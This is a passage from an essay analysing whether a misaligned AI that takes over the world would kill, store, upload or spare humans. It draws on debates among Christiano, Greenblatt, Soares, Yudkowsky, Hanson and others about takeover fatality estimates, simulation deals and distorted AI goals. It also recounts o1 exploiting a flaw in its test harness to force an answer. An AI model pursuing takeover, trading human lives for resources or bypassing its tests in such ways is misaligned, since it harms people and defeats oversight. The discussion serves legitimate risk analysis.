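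Others had the idea before Turchin. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and notes that it also appears in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

An AI that doesn't care about anyone could still expect to gain by sparing humans if it might be in a simulation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI can either take the Earth or leave it to humans. If its world is real, it loses one planet by leaving the Earth alone. If its world is a simulation, the Earth in it is worth nothing, but the simulators will give the AI ten real planets for sparing humans. If the chance that it is in a simulation is *p*, then by sparing humans it expects to gain 10*p* planets and lose 1 − *p*, so it comes out ahead if *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If the reward is a thousand planets, a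 chance of 0.1% is enough.

The AI has to guess what the simulators want. They might be testing its engineering, playing a game, or rehearsing a way to get rid of their own humans. If tests that reward cruelty are as likely as tests that reward kindness, their incentives cancel out. A defender can reply that the two kinds of test aren't equally likely. People about to build a powerful AI have an obvious reason to check whether it would spare them, while a simulator who only wanted to see its engineering would hardly mind if the AI left one planet alone.

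The AI also has to weigh the chance that it is being tested against other small risks. A comment in the discussion of *Alignment by default: the simulation hypothesis* points out that humans left alive have a tiny chance of building a rival AI. Sparing them might also slow the AI's expansion and leave it exposed slightly longer to aliens or a nearby supernova. These risks matter much less to an AI that can quickly take complete control of the solar system. Uploading might appeal to a cautious AI because uploads on its own hardware can't build a rival.

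According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Nate Soares, another AI researcher, thinks clever arguments about simulations will not trick a superintelligence into submission. The post disputes this and says earlier writers had not presented the argument in its strongest form.

If the hedge does work, the AI would treat people as well as it thinks its judges require. Keeping everyone in storage might not impress a judge who was testing for benevolence, so the AI would have some reason to run its uploads and make them happy. It could just as well decide to pass the test by leaving people in their bodies. It would lose this motive if it became convinced that its world was real or that the simulators wanted something else. But a good enough simulation would look exactly like reality, so the AI might never be sure that its world was real.

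Turchin also proposes what he calls an "acausal" deal between humans, the AI and any other intelligence, including aliens, the owners of simulations and the AI's own future versions. In an acausal deal, the parties never communicate. Each does its part because it predicts that the others will do theirs. An AI that accepted the deal would treat people well only as long as it expected the other minds, which it might never meet, to return the favour.

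### Crude goals and distorted preferences

In the cases so far, the AI wants people as a means to something else. It might instead have a final goal that is about people but isn't their welfare.

Suppose an AI's designers tell it to maximise the number of happy humans. It would have to run its uploads, because a stored scan isn't happy, and it would probably upload as many people as it could. Someone who would otherwise have died might be glad of this. But if each copy counts as another happy human, the AI does best to find the person who needs the least compute and is the easiest to please, then fill its hardware with copies of her, because running anyone else would leave room for fewer copies.

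Her life might also have very little in it. If the AI recognises happiness by a certain pattern of brain activity, it can hold that pattern steady and remove her friends, her work and her memories wherever they don't affect it. Shulman and Bostrom's simple utilitarian would also replace people, but only with minds that were really better off, whereas this AI would accept anything that fitted its definition. It would always keep its goal, but it would have no reason to keep any particular person once another mind could meet the definition using fewer resources.

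Training can also leave an AI with preferences about humans that nobody chose. In AI 2027, an earlier system, Agent-4, ends up with a mix of drives, including one to keep producing impressive research. After humanity is dead, its successor fills offices with bioengineered human-like creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They look at readouts all day and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. The real people stay in the memory bank, presumably because they would be less likely to approve of everything.

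An AI that insisted on real people might be worse for them. If it wanted their approval, it could upload them and edit out their ability to disapprove. If training had rewarded it for solving people's problems, it might keep them slightly ill or confused so that it always had problems to solve. It might also learn from human writing that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Such an AI would run its uploads rather than store them, and it would have no natural stopping point, unlike a researcher who eventually finishes an experiment. An AI that enjoys being needed, for example, has a reason to keep its uploads needy forever.

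Defenders of cryonics sometimes answer that an evil AI would be even harder to build than a kind one, since almost all possible goals have nothing to do with humans. But nobody will pick an AI's goals at random. If its makers try to make it care about people and nearly succeed, its goals are likely to involve people in some way, which would make it more likely to upload them than an AI whose goals don't involve them.

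### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much an AI's decision to upload people reveals about its motives. It can be written as

P(caring | uploads) = P(uploads | caring) × P(caring) ÷ P(uploads)

Here P(caring) is the chance that the AI cares about people, judged before anyone knows what it will do. P(uploads | caring) is the chance that it would upload them if it cared, and P(uploads) is the overall chance that it would upload them. The answer is the chance that it cares, given that it has uploaded them. The numbers below are invented.

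| Kind of AI | Chance beforehand | Chance that it uploads people | Out of 10,000 AIs, number that upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about people | 10% | 50% | 500 |
| Doesn't care, but has a use for uploads | 30% | 20% | 600 |
| Doesn't care, and has no use for them | 60% | 0.1% | 6 |

Of 10,000 such AIs, 1,106 upload people, and 500 of those care about them. Learning that an AI uploads people therefore raises the probability that it cares about them from 10% to about 45%, so it is still slightly more likely not to care.

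If an uncaring AI with a use for uploads has only a 2% chance of making them, the 600 in the table falls to 60, and the chance that an AI that uploads people cares about them rises to about 88%. Someone who assumes that labour is the only use will conclude that no uncaring superintelligence has any use for uploads. All 9,000 uncaring AIs then belong in the bottom row, only nine of them upload anyone, and the chance rises to about 98%. The confidence of the cryonics argument comes largely from leaving out uncaring AIs that have a use for uploads.

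It isn't obvious how large that middle figure should be. As an AI becomes more capable, it can replace uploads with simpler models for research and prediction, which lowers the figure. But its resources also grow, so uploading takes a smaller share of them and even a trivial use may justify it. Neither effect makes much difference to an AI with distorted preferences about real people, because it won't accept a substitute and may be willing to use almost any amount of resources to upload them.

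Whether a caring AI would upload people is just as uncertain. It might prefer to cure their diseases and leave them in their bodies. In *Cryonics wants to be small, or why should the future want you?*, one participant asks whether an advanced posthuman civilisation would even see "frozen primitive men" as human. If it didn't, it could be kind to its own members and still not revive the frozen people.

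Consent also matters. Suppose the AI scans everyone by force, which a caring AI would do only 2% of the time, and the other figures stay the same. Then 20 caring AIs would upload people, compared with 606 uncaring ones. The chance that the AI cares would fall from 10% to about 3%, so being uploaded by force would be a reason to think worse of it. A caring AI might still use force in an emergency, such as a disease that was about to kill everyone and left no time to ask.

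What a person has observed also matters. Someone who sees robots scanning brains has to allow for an AI that will store the scans and never run them. She can rule that out if she wakes up as an upload, but a caring AI might run only one copy of her while an experimenter runs a thousand. If every uncaring AI with a use for uploads made a thousand copies of each person, only about one in 1,200 of the uploads in the example would be run by an AI that cared. Philosophers disagree about whether she should count copies this way when she estimates which kind of AI is running her.

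The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because an AI could treat its uploads well without caring about them. If every caring AI treated its uploads well, and a quarter of the 600 AIs in the middle row did too, perhaps to impress a possible judge or please a buyer, then 650 of the 1,106 AIs, or about 59%, would treat people well. But some of the uploads whose AIs didn't care about them would be safe only until the judge seemed unlikely or the sale went through, and some of the caring AIs could harm people by mistake.

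The result also depends on how likely a caring AI was to begin with. If that chance was 1% instead of 10%, and the other 9 percentage points go to AIs with no use for uploads, learning that the AI uploaded people raises it only to about 8%. Anyone who relies on this argument therefore still needs reasons to expect that some AIs will care about people and that the others would rarely want to run a human mind. The effort of uploading affects only how often those other AIs would do it, and that effort is smaller for a more powerful AI.

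## The argument that slight concern is enough because emulations are cheap

The calculation above divided AIs into those that care about people and those that don't, but an AI might also care very slightly, as one concern among many. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, think even slight concern could be enough for a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want, to keep people alive after taking control of the world. It would have such vast resources that keeping eight billion people alive would use only a tiny share, and running them as uploads might use even less.

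### How little an AI would have to care

Christiano made the argument in reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, which explains why an AI indifferent to humanity would still destroy it. Plants, animals and people contain energy that the AI could burn to grow faster. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. People left alive might also build a rival AI.

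Christiano answered that the AI would gain very little by killing everyone. He guessed that doing so would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, mainly because it could expand without slowing down to keep the Earth habitable. If the gain is that small, even a tiny preference about people, for or against them, will outweigh it. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that we spend far more on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods that most of us doubt exist.

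He also points out that humans, the one intelligent species we know, care a little about what weaker creatures want, and he thinks we would collectively give much more than a millionth of our resources to protecting them. Anyone confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth has to explain why it would be a million times less kind than we are. Humans became kind without anyone aiming for it, whereas developers reward AIs for doing what people like and train them to imitate human writing. A mind with many miscellaneous drives also has many chances to end up with a kind one, and a drive that weak would rarely hurt its performance during training.

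Christiano finds one counterargument fairly compelling. Human kindness evolved while our ancestors were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, and that training might remove whatever kindness it had. He thinks this would happen only if kindness made the AI worse at its training tasks.

He still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%. He mainly worries that AIs at war with each other, or an AI too weak to feel safe, would have much more than a billionth to gain from killing people.

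### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Greenblatt gives a fuller set of numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If a misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die and puts the chance that everyone dies at about 25%.

| Cause of death | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction |
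|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No single figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Industrial expansion kills people as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. A takeover kills them on purpose if having fewer humans around makes it easier for the AI to win or stay in power. The takeover figures apply only if expansion has not already killed everyone. The three extinction probabilities add up to 24%. In the remaining cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average across all cases is roughly half of humanity.

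Slight concern mainly reduces the risk from the first cause. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to save them. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that the motive exists and is sufficient. He raises this slightly because some AIs would care much more, and others might not want to expand quickly.

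A small motive could fail for several reasons. Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and a patient AI would lose far less than a billionth of what it will eventually own by waiting that long. But an impatient AI that valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.08% of the total value in a month, which is nearly a million times a billionth. Several AIs might also be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never act on the motive, as people and organisations rarely do a good job of pursuing aims they barely care about.

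The 85% is the most disputed number. One reader of the notes would go no higher than 10–15%, and attributed most of that to possible trade with aliens. He argued that developers skilled enough to make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover. Replacing 85% with 15% leaves only a 12% chance that a small motive exists and suffices, and expansion would then kill most people in the large majority of takeovers. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of his confidence to trade, including the deals with unseen judges discussed earlier, and 40% to the AI's own kindness.

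His definition of death also affects the total. He counts a forced upload as death if the person would object to it on reflection, including when she objects because of how the AI treats her afterwards. Someone who is glad to have been uploaded counts as a survivor, which assumes that the upload is the same person.

### The cost of keeping people

The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. This is the area of a disc with the Earth's radius, 6.4 million metres, divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, 150 billion metres. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), uses this fraction as the share of sunlight a Dyson sphere would lose by leaving a hole for the Earth. He also notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would be enough for everyone.

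The rest of the table is arithmetic based on the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and an assumed 20 watts per emulation, the power a human brain uses.

| Way of keeping eight billion people | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the Earth its sunlight | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Keep their bodies running in shelters | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Run them as emulations | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
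| Store their scans without running them | Almost none | Almost none |

If emulations were as efficient as brains, emulating everyone would take about 4 parts in 10¹⁶ of the Sun's output, roughly a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Today's computers are nowhere near that efficient, but each emulation would have to use about 20 million watts before running all of them took as much power as the AI would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

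Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters would take only about five times as much energy as emulating them. The real gap would be wider, because a shelter also needs to produce food and clean air. But neither option would use a noticeable part of one star's energy, and the AI may have billions of galaxies within reach.

For a patient AI, the delay at the start would also matter more than the energy used to spare people, because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep moving out of reach. In the notes, Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take probably less than a billionth of all resources, and keeping people only as uploads perhaps a trillionth. In an earlier discussion, he thought uploads might take anywhere from as many resources as living people to a thousandth as many. The AI would have to round everyone up either way, to shelter them or to scan them, and he expected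 the two delays to be comparable.

An AI that cares enough to collect eight billion people and scan their brains can probably spare the resources to let them keep their bodies. This weakens the idea that it would upload people to save resources.

### Running people or storing them

A reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that if cost did lead the AI to choose emulations over bodies, it would also lead the AI to choose stored scans over emulations. The AI could keep everyone paused until it met another AI that valued biological minds, which he thought very unlikely.

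Greenblatt accepted that storing people forever would amount to killing them, but replied that running some uploads would take so few resources on a cosmic scale that an AI with any motive to do it would go ahead. On the figures above, the AI would only have to care enough to use a tiny part of one star's output. But it would need a motive to run people, not just to store them. An AI that wants people to have lives has that motive, because stored scans alone give it nothing it wants. If it only wants to preserve a record of humanity, as a museum preserves extinct animals, the scans are enough and running them would waste resources, however few.

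The same question came up in 2024, when Greenblatt criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, for telling the public that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. Kaj Sotala, who has written about the advantages of digital minds, thought this was a quibble. If a few people survived as brain scans that the AI could treat as cruelly as it liked, he said, most reasonable people would consider that no better than everyone dying. Others answered that Greenblatt meant a much better outcome, in which humans get a solar system or two and live fairly decent lives.

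One participant noticed that the two sides were picturing different futures. When people at MIRI conceded that an AI might be slightly nice, they imagined brain states stored on a hard drive until someone bought them. Their critics imagined a violent coup that might kill many people but leave the survivors living normal lives under surveillance. He argued that the difference in resources between these futures would be close to zero for an AI that controlled galaxies. He concluded that a preference strong enough to make the AI save brain states should also be strong enough to make it keep people in their bodies, especially since people want this so much.

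The inference works if the AI cares about what people want, but not if it wants something else that happens to involve them. In a later discussion, someone recalled that Jeff Bezos paid to raise the Apollo 11 rocket's engines from the sea floor and gave them to a museum. Billionaires do spend money on things that bring them no profit, but the rest of us don't get to choose which things. An AI might similarly choose to provide storage space for our brain scans.

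Even a considerate AI might not get people's clear consent to uploading. One commenter imagined it letting people choose between dying, living in a shelter at some modest standard, and becoming uploads who live perhaps a thousand times better. He expected most people to choose uploading after thinking it over, but was reluctant to call this consent because the AI had created the situation. Another said that many religious people, who expect their souls to live on, would be more frightened of being uploaded and traded to aliens than of dying. Greenblatt replied that an AI could easily have a rule against uploading people who regard it as death, unless there was no better option, and that following the rule would take very few extra resources.

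An AI that ran its uploads might still limit the resources they used. If it ran them at a hundredth of normal speed, they would need about a hundredth of the power and might never notice. It could save more by leaving details out of the emulation, but that would be more likely to harm them. Hanson expected many early uploads to go mad because such details were missing.

### A small share of a huge fortune

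Yudkowsky accepts that keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources, but says this is beside the point. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, who had about $170 billion. $77 is about the same fraction of that fortune as the sunlight reaching the Earth is of the Sun's output, yet Arnault won't give you $77 just because he is rich. If he spent it on an expensive biscuit, his wealth would explain very little of the purchase compared with his wanting the biscuit. Yudkowsky adds that if engineers could make an AI want people to live, it wouldn't even need a large solar system to support them, because the 800 billion watts required is only a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

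Christiano and Greenblatt can accept the comparison, since they claim that an AI probably wouldn't be entirely indifferent, not that an indifferent AI would be generous. It is harder to say whether an AI that cares slightly will devote even a small amount of resources to acting on that concern.

A commenter used an analogy about fruit to explain the problem with this argument. Someone who would pay $5 for a peach and five cents for an apple doesn't spend 1% of her fruit budget on apples. She buys peaches every time, unless she gets tired of them. In the same way, an AI that slightly likes having humans around, but prefers what it could do with another galaxy, will take the galaxy every time, even though the galaxy is only a billionth of what it can reach.

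Suppose, using another commenter's invented numbers, that an AI loses one unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 units for every star it can use. It would give up at most eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so the AI would kill everyone if sparing them meant giving up a galaxy that size. Even if uploading them took only a thousandth as many stars, that would be 100 million, more than twelve times as many as the AI would give up.

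Greenblatt replied that he uses "caring slightly" differently, to mean that the AI will actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however much that turns out to be. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or wipe out aliens to take their planet when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would have no reason to spare the people using some of it.

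The two sides disagree about what sort of concern training is likely to produce. The commenter thought concern that grows with wealth described some human behaviour well, but not AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its results. Such training could instil a rule against harming people as well as a preference for certain outcomes, so the method alone doesn't determine which kind of concern an AI would have. But the hope that slight concern is enough depends on something close to Greenblatt's kind. With the other kind, finding a way to keep people with fewer resources helps only if it requires less than a fixed amount, which may be very small compared with a galaxy.

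### Caring about the right thing

Soares's main objection is that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as achieving full alignment. Another sceptic made a similar point in reply to Greenblatt, arguing that if developers could reliably give an AI a little of the right concern, they could presumably give it more.

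Soares expects that an AI with a weak preference about humans could best satisfy it with something other than the humans who exist. He compares this to our wish to preserve nature. People who love the natural world would probably change it if they had enough power, perhaps by removing the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that liked humans could make equally large improvements to us, and Soares would not count the result as humanity surviving.

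He and Yudkowsky develop this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and will spend a billionth of the universe's resources on it. It might grant every wish that fits an energy budget, and so destroy humanity when someone wished for that. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s. It might also decide that almost every living thing counts as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms.

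In one of Soares and Yudkowsky's examples, an AI digitises everyone's brain to save matter, puts the uploads in a simulated world and leaves them alone. The first uploads to master that world make themselves its permanent dictators, and the rest have to live under them until the stars burn out. The AI has no wish to hurt anyone, but it doesn't care how the uploads treat each other. This indifference is easy to overlook when the question is whether the AI itself will be cruel to them. Soares and Yudkowsky stress that their cases are illustrations, not predictions.

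Christiano thinks they exaggerate how precise the concern has to be. A person who wanted to help weaker creatures, and saw that they hated the help, would try something else. She wouldn't need a complete theory of their interests to realise they didn't want her to kill them. Soares replied that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. For instance, an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them rather than kill them.

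Greenblatt imagines humans in the AI's position, meeting aliens who want to go on living on their own planet. He doubts that we would do anything to them that they considered as bad as death. A commenter agreed that we would care somewhat about their wishes, but thought we might upload them anyway, because the same resources could then support vastly more minds. If the commenter is right, an AI with roughly human kindness could upload people by force and believe that it was doing good.

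Christiano's reply works best against cases where people can see what is happening and object. An AI that cared even slightly about their objections would notice that most of them didn't want to be uploaded, or didn't want a dictator. The reply works less well if the AI can change what people want, and an AI can edit an upload far more easily than it can edit a biological brain.

### Survival without power

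Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these debates, gives perhaps a 20% chance that AI drives humanity extinct, about 2% that humans get a significant part of the reachable universe, and 1% that the AI warps humanity's future badly against its wishes. That leaves about 77% for a future in which people survive and may live well, but never again have much power.

Nesov's reason is that future AIs may be minimally aligned. Developers train language models on human writing and then train them to be agreeable assistants, which could leave them with about as much concern for us as we would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. We might not share the planet equally with the octopuses, but we probably wouldn't let them die out. He adds that if early AIs of this kind manage to pause the development of superintelligence, the systems that later take charge are more likely to share the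 early AIs' values.

Uploading fits this future well. Nesov suggests that the way to save humanity that takes the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone at once, then run them or rebuild their bodies later, when it is more convenient. The AI could then start large-scale industry on Earth immediately, and he estimates that it would lose a galaxy for every few years of delay. He intends the storage to be temporary, but the people in storage would have no way to make sure that the AI ever ran them or rebuilt their bodies.

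He also includes the resources needed to look after the survivors. A superintelligence would govern their world to keep it a good place to live, and would stop them from doing any harm, perhaps by giving them no direct access to physical reality. He thinks this would take only modestly more resources and wouldn't require any changes to their minds. Governing them this way would prevent the dictatorship that Soares and Yudkowsky describe. But an AI that takes the trouble to govern people well cares about how their lives go, which is more than wanting them to exist.

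One critic asked whether humanity might matter to a superintelligence about as much as a single stranger matters to a billionaire. Nesov conceded that the fact that emulations need few resources helps only if the AI already cares about humanity as a whole. Soares and Yudkowsky would regard even humanity's survival as emulations as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, since humanity would lose nearly all of the universe. Someone who only hopes for a good life as an upload may mind that loss much less.

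### What tests on present models can tell us

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues measured language models' preferences by repeatedly asking which of two outcomes they would rather see, then looking for a scale of values that would explain the answers. Larger models chose more consistently. The answers also implied exchange rates between lives, some of them disturbing. For example, a model might value people in one country above people in another, or AIs above some humans.

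Such preferences may depend heavily on how the researcher asks. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested models' cultural values and found that the answers changed with the format of the question. A model forced to choose between two options will also appear to have a preference even if it has none or would otherwise have refused to rank the lives.

Even perfectly stable answers would be little evidence of whether a model has slight concern for people. Most models would presumably prefer a world with people to the same world without them, and one of Greenblatt's critics expects the same of most misaligned AIs, because humans are so prominent in their training data. But the AI in this argument has to choose between people and a galaxy it could use for something else. No test has given a model that choice for real, and a preference a billionth as strong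 as the model's other goals would be far too weak to show up in a few thousand answers.

Soares and Yudkowsky similarly warn that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice. The habits that make it behave well in a chat window may produce very different behaviour once it can rebuild the world. Yudkowsky draws a more worrying lesson from a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the program and made it output the answer. He argues that training an AI on harder and harder problems teaches it to pursue its goals this tenaciously, and that a tenacious AI is less likely to leave even a little sunlight unused.

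The test shows that o1 persisted at a task researchers had set, and the task involved no trade-off between success and anyone's life. Christiano could point out that the same training also gives models a lot of practice at helping people. But present models have never had the power to do without us, so their behaviour can't show which of these habits would last if they had it.

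## Whether an AI and the people it uploads would share interests

Premise 2 is that once people have become software, they and the AI will need so many of the same things that the AI will look after them while looking after itself. This could be true even if the AI didn't care about people at all, just as two sailors who dislike each other will still both bail out a leaking boat.

The same sailors may fight over the last of the drinking water. The blog post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* points out that two people can have the same values without gaining anything from each other. If each wants pleasure only for himself, neither has a reason to provide any for the other. The post compares what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what she would gain if that economy were devoted to pleasing her. Premise 2 is only that an AI pursuing its own ends will happen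 to serve the uploads' ends, not that it will be devoted to them.

### What uploading changes

Living people need conditions that machines might be better off without. In a comment on Hanson's blog post *Chalmers Reply #2*, a reader imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They might also shade the Earth, since computers are easier to cool in a cold climate. The AIs would outvote ten billion humans, but uploads could side with the AIs, because uploads don't breathe and their servers would last longer in air without oxygen.

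Uploads and the AI would also depend on the same power stations and chip factories, and they would all want to protect the data centres from a solar storm or a hostile group. Chalmers suggests that the wish to stay alive might lead emulated people to value emulations more highly than biological humans do. If so, they might even side with the AI against humans who wanted to switch the machines off.

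After uploading, people might be able to keep up with the AI. Chalmers describes four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means little or no contact with the AIs, perhaps by living in a virtual world, and he thinks many people would dislike being cut off from progress. Inferiority means sharing a world with AIs that think enormously faster, which may be unworkable and would make our lives less significant. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. To match the speed of machines, they would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually. An enhanced upload could understand the AI's projects, work on them as an equal and own property under the same laws.

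Uploads don't need a biosphere, so uploading removes one reason for an indifferent AI to kill people. But this doesn't give the AI a reason to keep uploads running instead of deleting them, so someone who believes premise 2 still has to show that the AI gains something by doing so.

### Two uses for the same servers

An upload probably needs far more hardware than a mind designed for computers, because it has to copy the brain's details, while an AI's designers can use any method that works. Sotala cites an estimate that running an upload in real time would most likely take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ calculations per second. He also mentions estimates of 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ for running a mind. These figures are old and very rough, but the reason to expect a gap doesn't depend on them.

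An AI that owned a data centre performing 10²² calculations per second could run 10,000 uploads at 10¹⁸ each, or 100 million designed minds at 10¹⁴ each. If the AI wanted to design a giant telescope and the uploads wanted to go on living, they would all help to put out a fire in the building, but each upload would take the place of 10,000 designed minds that could be working on the telescope. If an upload needed 10²⁵ calculations per second, the whole data centre could run only one, at a thousandth of normal speed.

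The uploads could offer to work. If they use a fraction *x* of the servers and their work increases total capacity by a fraction *g*, the AI is left with (1 − *x*)(1 + *g*) times the capacity it would have had without them. It gains only if *g* is greater than *x*/(1 − *x*), so uploads who use 10% of the servers have to increase the total by more than 11%. Even then, the AI might gain more by using the same 10% to run engineers it designed. It has a reason to employ an upload only if she can do something that 10,000 designed engineers can't.

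Trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything, but this may not give an AI a reason to keep an upload running. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because typing would take time away from surgery. The surgeon can't turn her secretary into a second surgeon, but an AI can do something very similar, because an upload's hardware can run another mind as soon as the upload is gone.

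Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, make a similar point about war. Massacring a human population destroys the country's production, but a conqueror who replaces a population of digital minds and leaves the hardware intact can take over its production. Running on the same kind of hardware as the AI could therefore put uploads in more danger, because the AI would have more use for their hardware.

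If the AI wanted only one telescope, it could end the rivalry by building more servers. If it always wanted a larger one, it could use the new servers for that too. The uploads might need only a tiny share of the resources, since a small part of one star's energy output could run everyone now alive. An AI that cared slightly about people might be willing to give up that share. But premise 2 is supposed to hold even for an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and such an AI has no reason to give up even a tiny amount if it gets nothing in return.

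Enhancing uploads makes their competition with the AI for hardware worse. An upload who runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain needs roughly 1,000 times as much compute as one who runs at human speed, and one who also has a larger memory and more trains of thought needs still more. Chalmers's integrated humans might be better company for a superintelligence, but each would take up far more of its hardware than an ordinary upload.

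### What each side loses without the other

If the AI controls the hardware, the uploads always depend on it to power and repair their servers and to keep their programs running. If they all stopped, the AI would lose whatever work they did but free up their servers. It may therefore have no reason to care about the uploads' survival, even though they have a strong reason to care about its survival.

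Uploads would have more influence if they could do damage. In *3. Uploading*, a post about the politics of a society with uploads, Roger Dearnaley argues that oppression becomes harder to sustain as technology advances, because a few angry people with technical skills can do enormous harm. A reader doubted that this would apply to uploads, since whoever runs them could power down the troublemakers or copy them less often.

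The reader's point is even stronger when a superintelligence runs the uploads. It could inspect their plans and would not have to give them access to anything important. Uploads could threaten it only if they controlled something it needed and could not easily take back, such as a power station. People might arrange this before a superintelligence existed, but they could hardly do so after it had scanned them.

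### Law among unequal minds

Hanson thinks people should worry less about an AI's values and more about whether it obeys the law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks which country you would move to if you had to leave your own. You would probably look for a place where you could prosper without fear of theft or violence, rather than study a survey of the inhabitants' values. Once robots become vastly more capable than humans, he says, we will be like people choosing a country to retire to. We will have few skills to sell, but we can live on our savings if the robots respect our property, and in such a rich world even modest savings should buy a comfortable life.

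Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, proposes contracts between older and younger generations. He argues that machines might honour these contracts because breaking them could weaken the other contracts on which the machines' own society depends. An upload could belong to the older generation, as a retiree who rents a server with her savings.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post about Hanson's idea, explains how law could protect the weak even if nobody cared about them. Members of a large group agree to side with any member whom others attack. A would-be robber has to gather a majority before he acts, and anyone he approaches may report him. People also have a selfish reason not to join him, because one successful robbery makes the next easier, and they might be the next victims. The argument doesn't depend on empathy, so it could apply to a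 society of AIs that felt none.

This argument depends on no single member being stronger than all the others together. According to the post, an agent with that much power already has its majority and need not worry about the law. A superintelligence that has taken over the world is in this position. The argument is more promising if there are thousands of AIs of similar strength, since their fear of each other might also protect the uploads.

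But those AIs might agree to rob only the uploads. According to the post, an obvious dividing line makes this easier, because each member of the majority expects the others to join in and doesn't expect to be next. The post recommends a wide variety of robots and human-machine hybrids to blur the line. Enhanced uploads would help blur it, but AIs could still distinguish minds that began as human brains from the rest, or minds that own servers from those that don't.

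A 2016 review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* on the economics site Econlib calls his case for humans as safe retirees "much weaker than it looks". Chalmers doubts that a superintelligence would respect our legal system, and adds that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. We have elaborate property laws, but a builder can pave over an anthill without breaking any of them or making his bank think he will default on his mortgage. Similarly, an AI might be able to break its promises to uploads without making other AIs doubt that it will keep its promises to them.

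Hanson wants the AIs to use the same law for humans as for themselves, so that they would treat uploads as owners rather than like ants. But someone would have to give the AIs a reason to do this. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* asked why engineers who could make robots value the law would stop there, since they could presumably give them other values too. If the AI respects the uploads' rights because its makers taught it to, the uploads still depend on its values.

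Even a law that AIs obey may not protect uploads for long. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happen as often as they have in history, but on a digital timescale, a person would have to survive an implausibly large number of them. Suppose a society of AIs lives 1,000 times faster than we do and confiscates everyone's property once in each of its centuries. Someone living at normal human speed would face a confiscation about every five weeks, or 800 in 80 years. An upload who ran as fast as the AIs would face about one in what felt like a lifetime, but she would need 1,000 times as much compute as an upload running at human speed.

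Bostrom and Shulman think that human security would require extremely stable institutions, perhaps with the help of "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together, as long as each could detect any trick the other had hidden in it. An upload couldn't detect a superintelligence's tricks. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less capable side could design the bot and let the other side inspect it, but this works only if the less capable side can design a good enough bot. The bot would also need a computer that the superintelligence couldn't switch off.

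### Agreement that the AI has made

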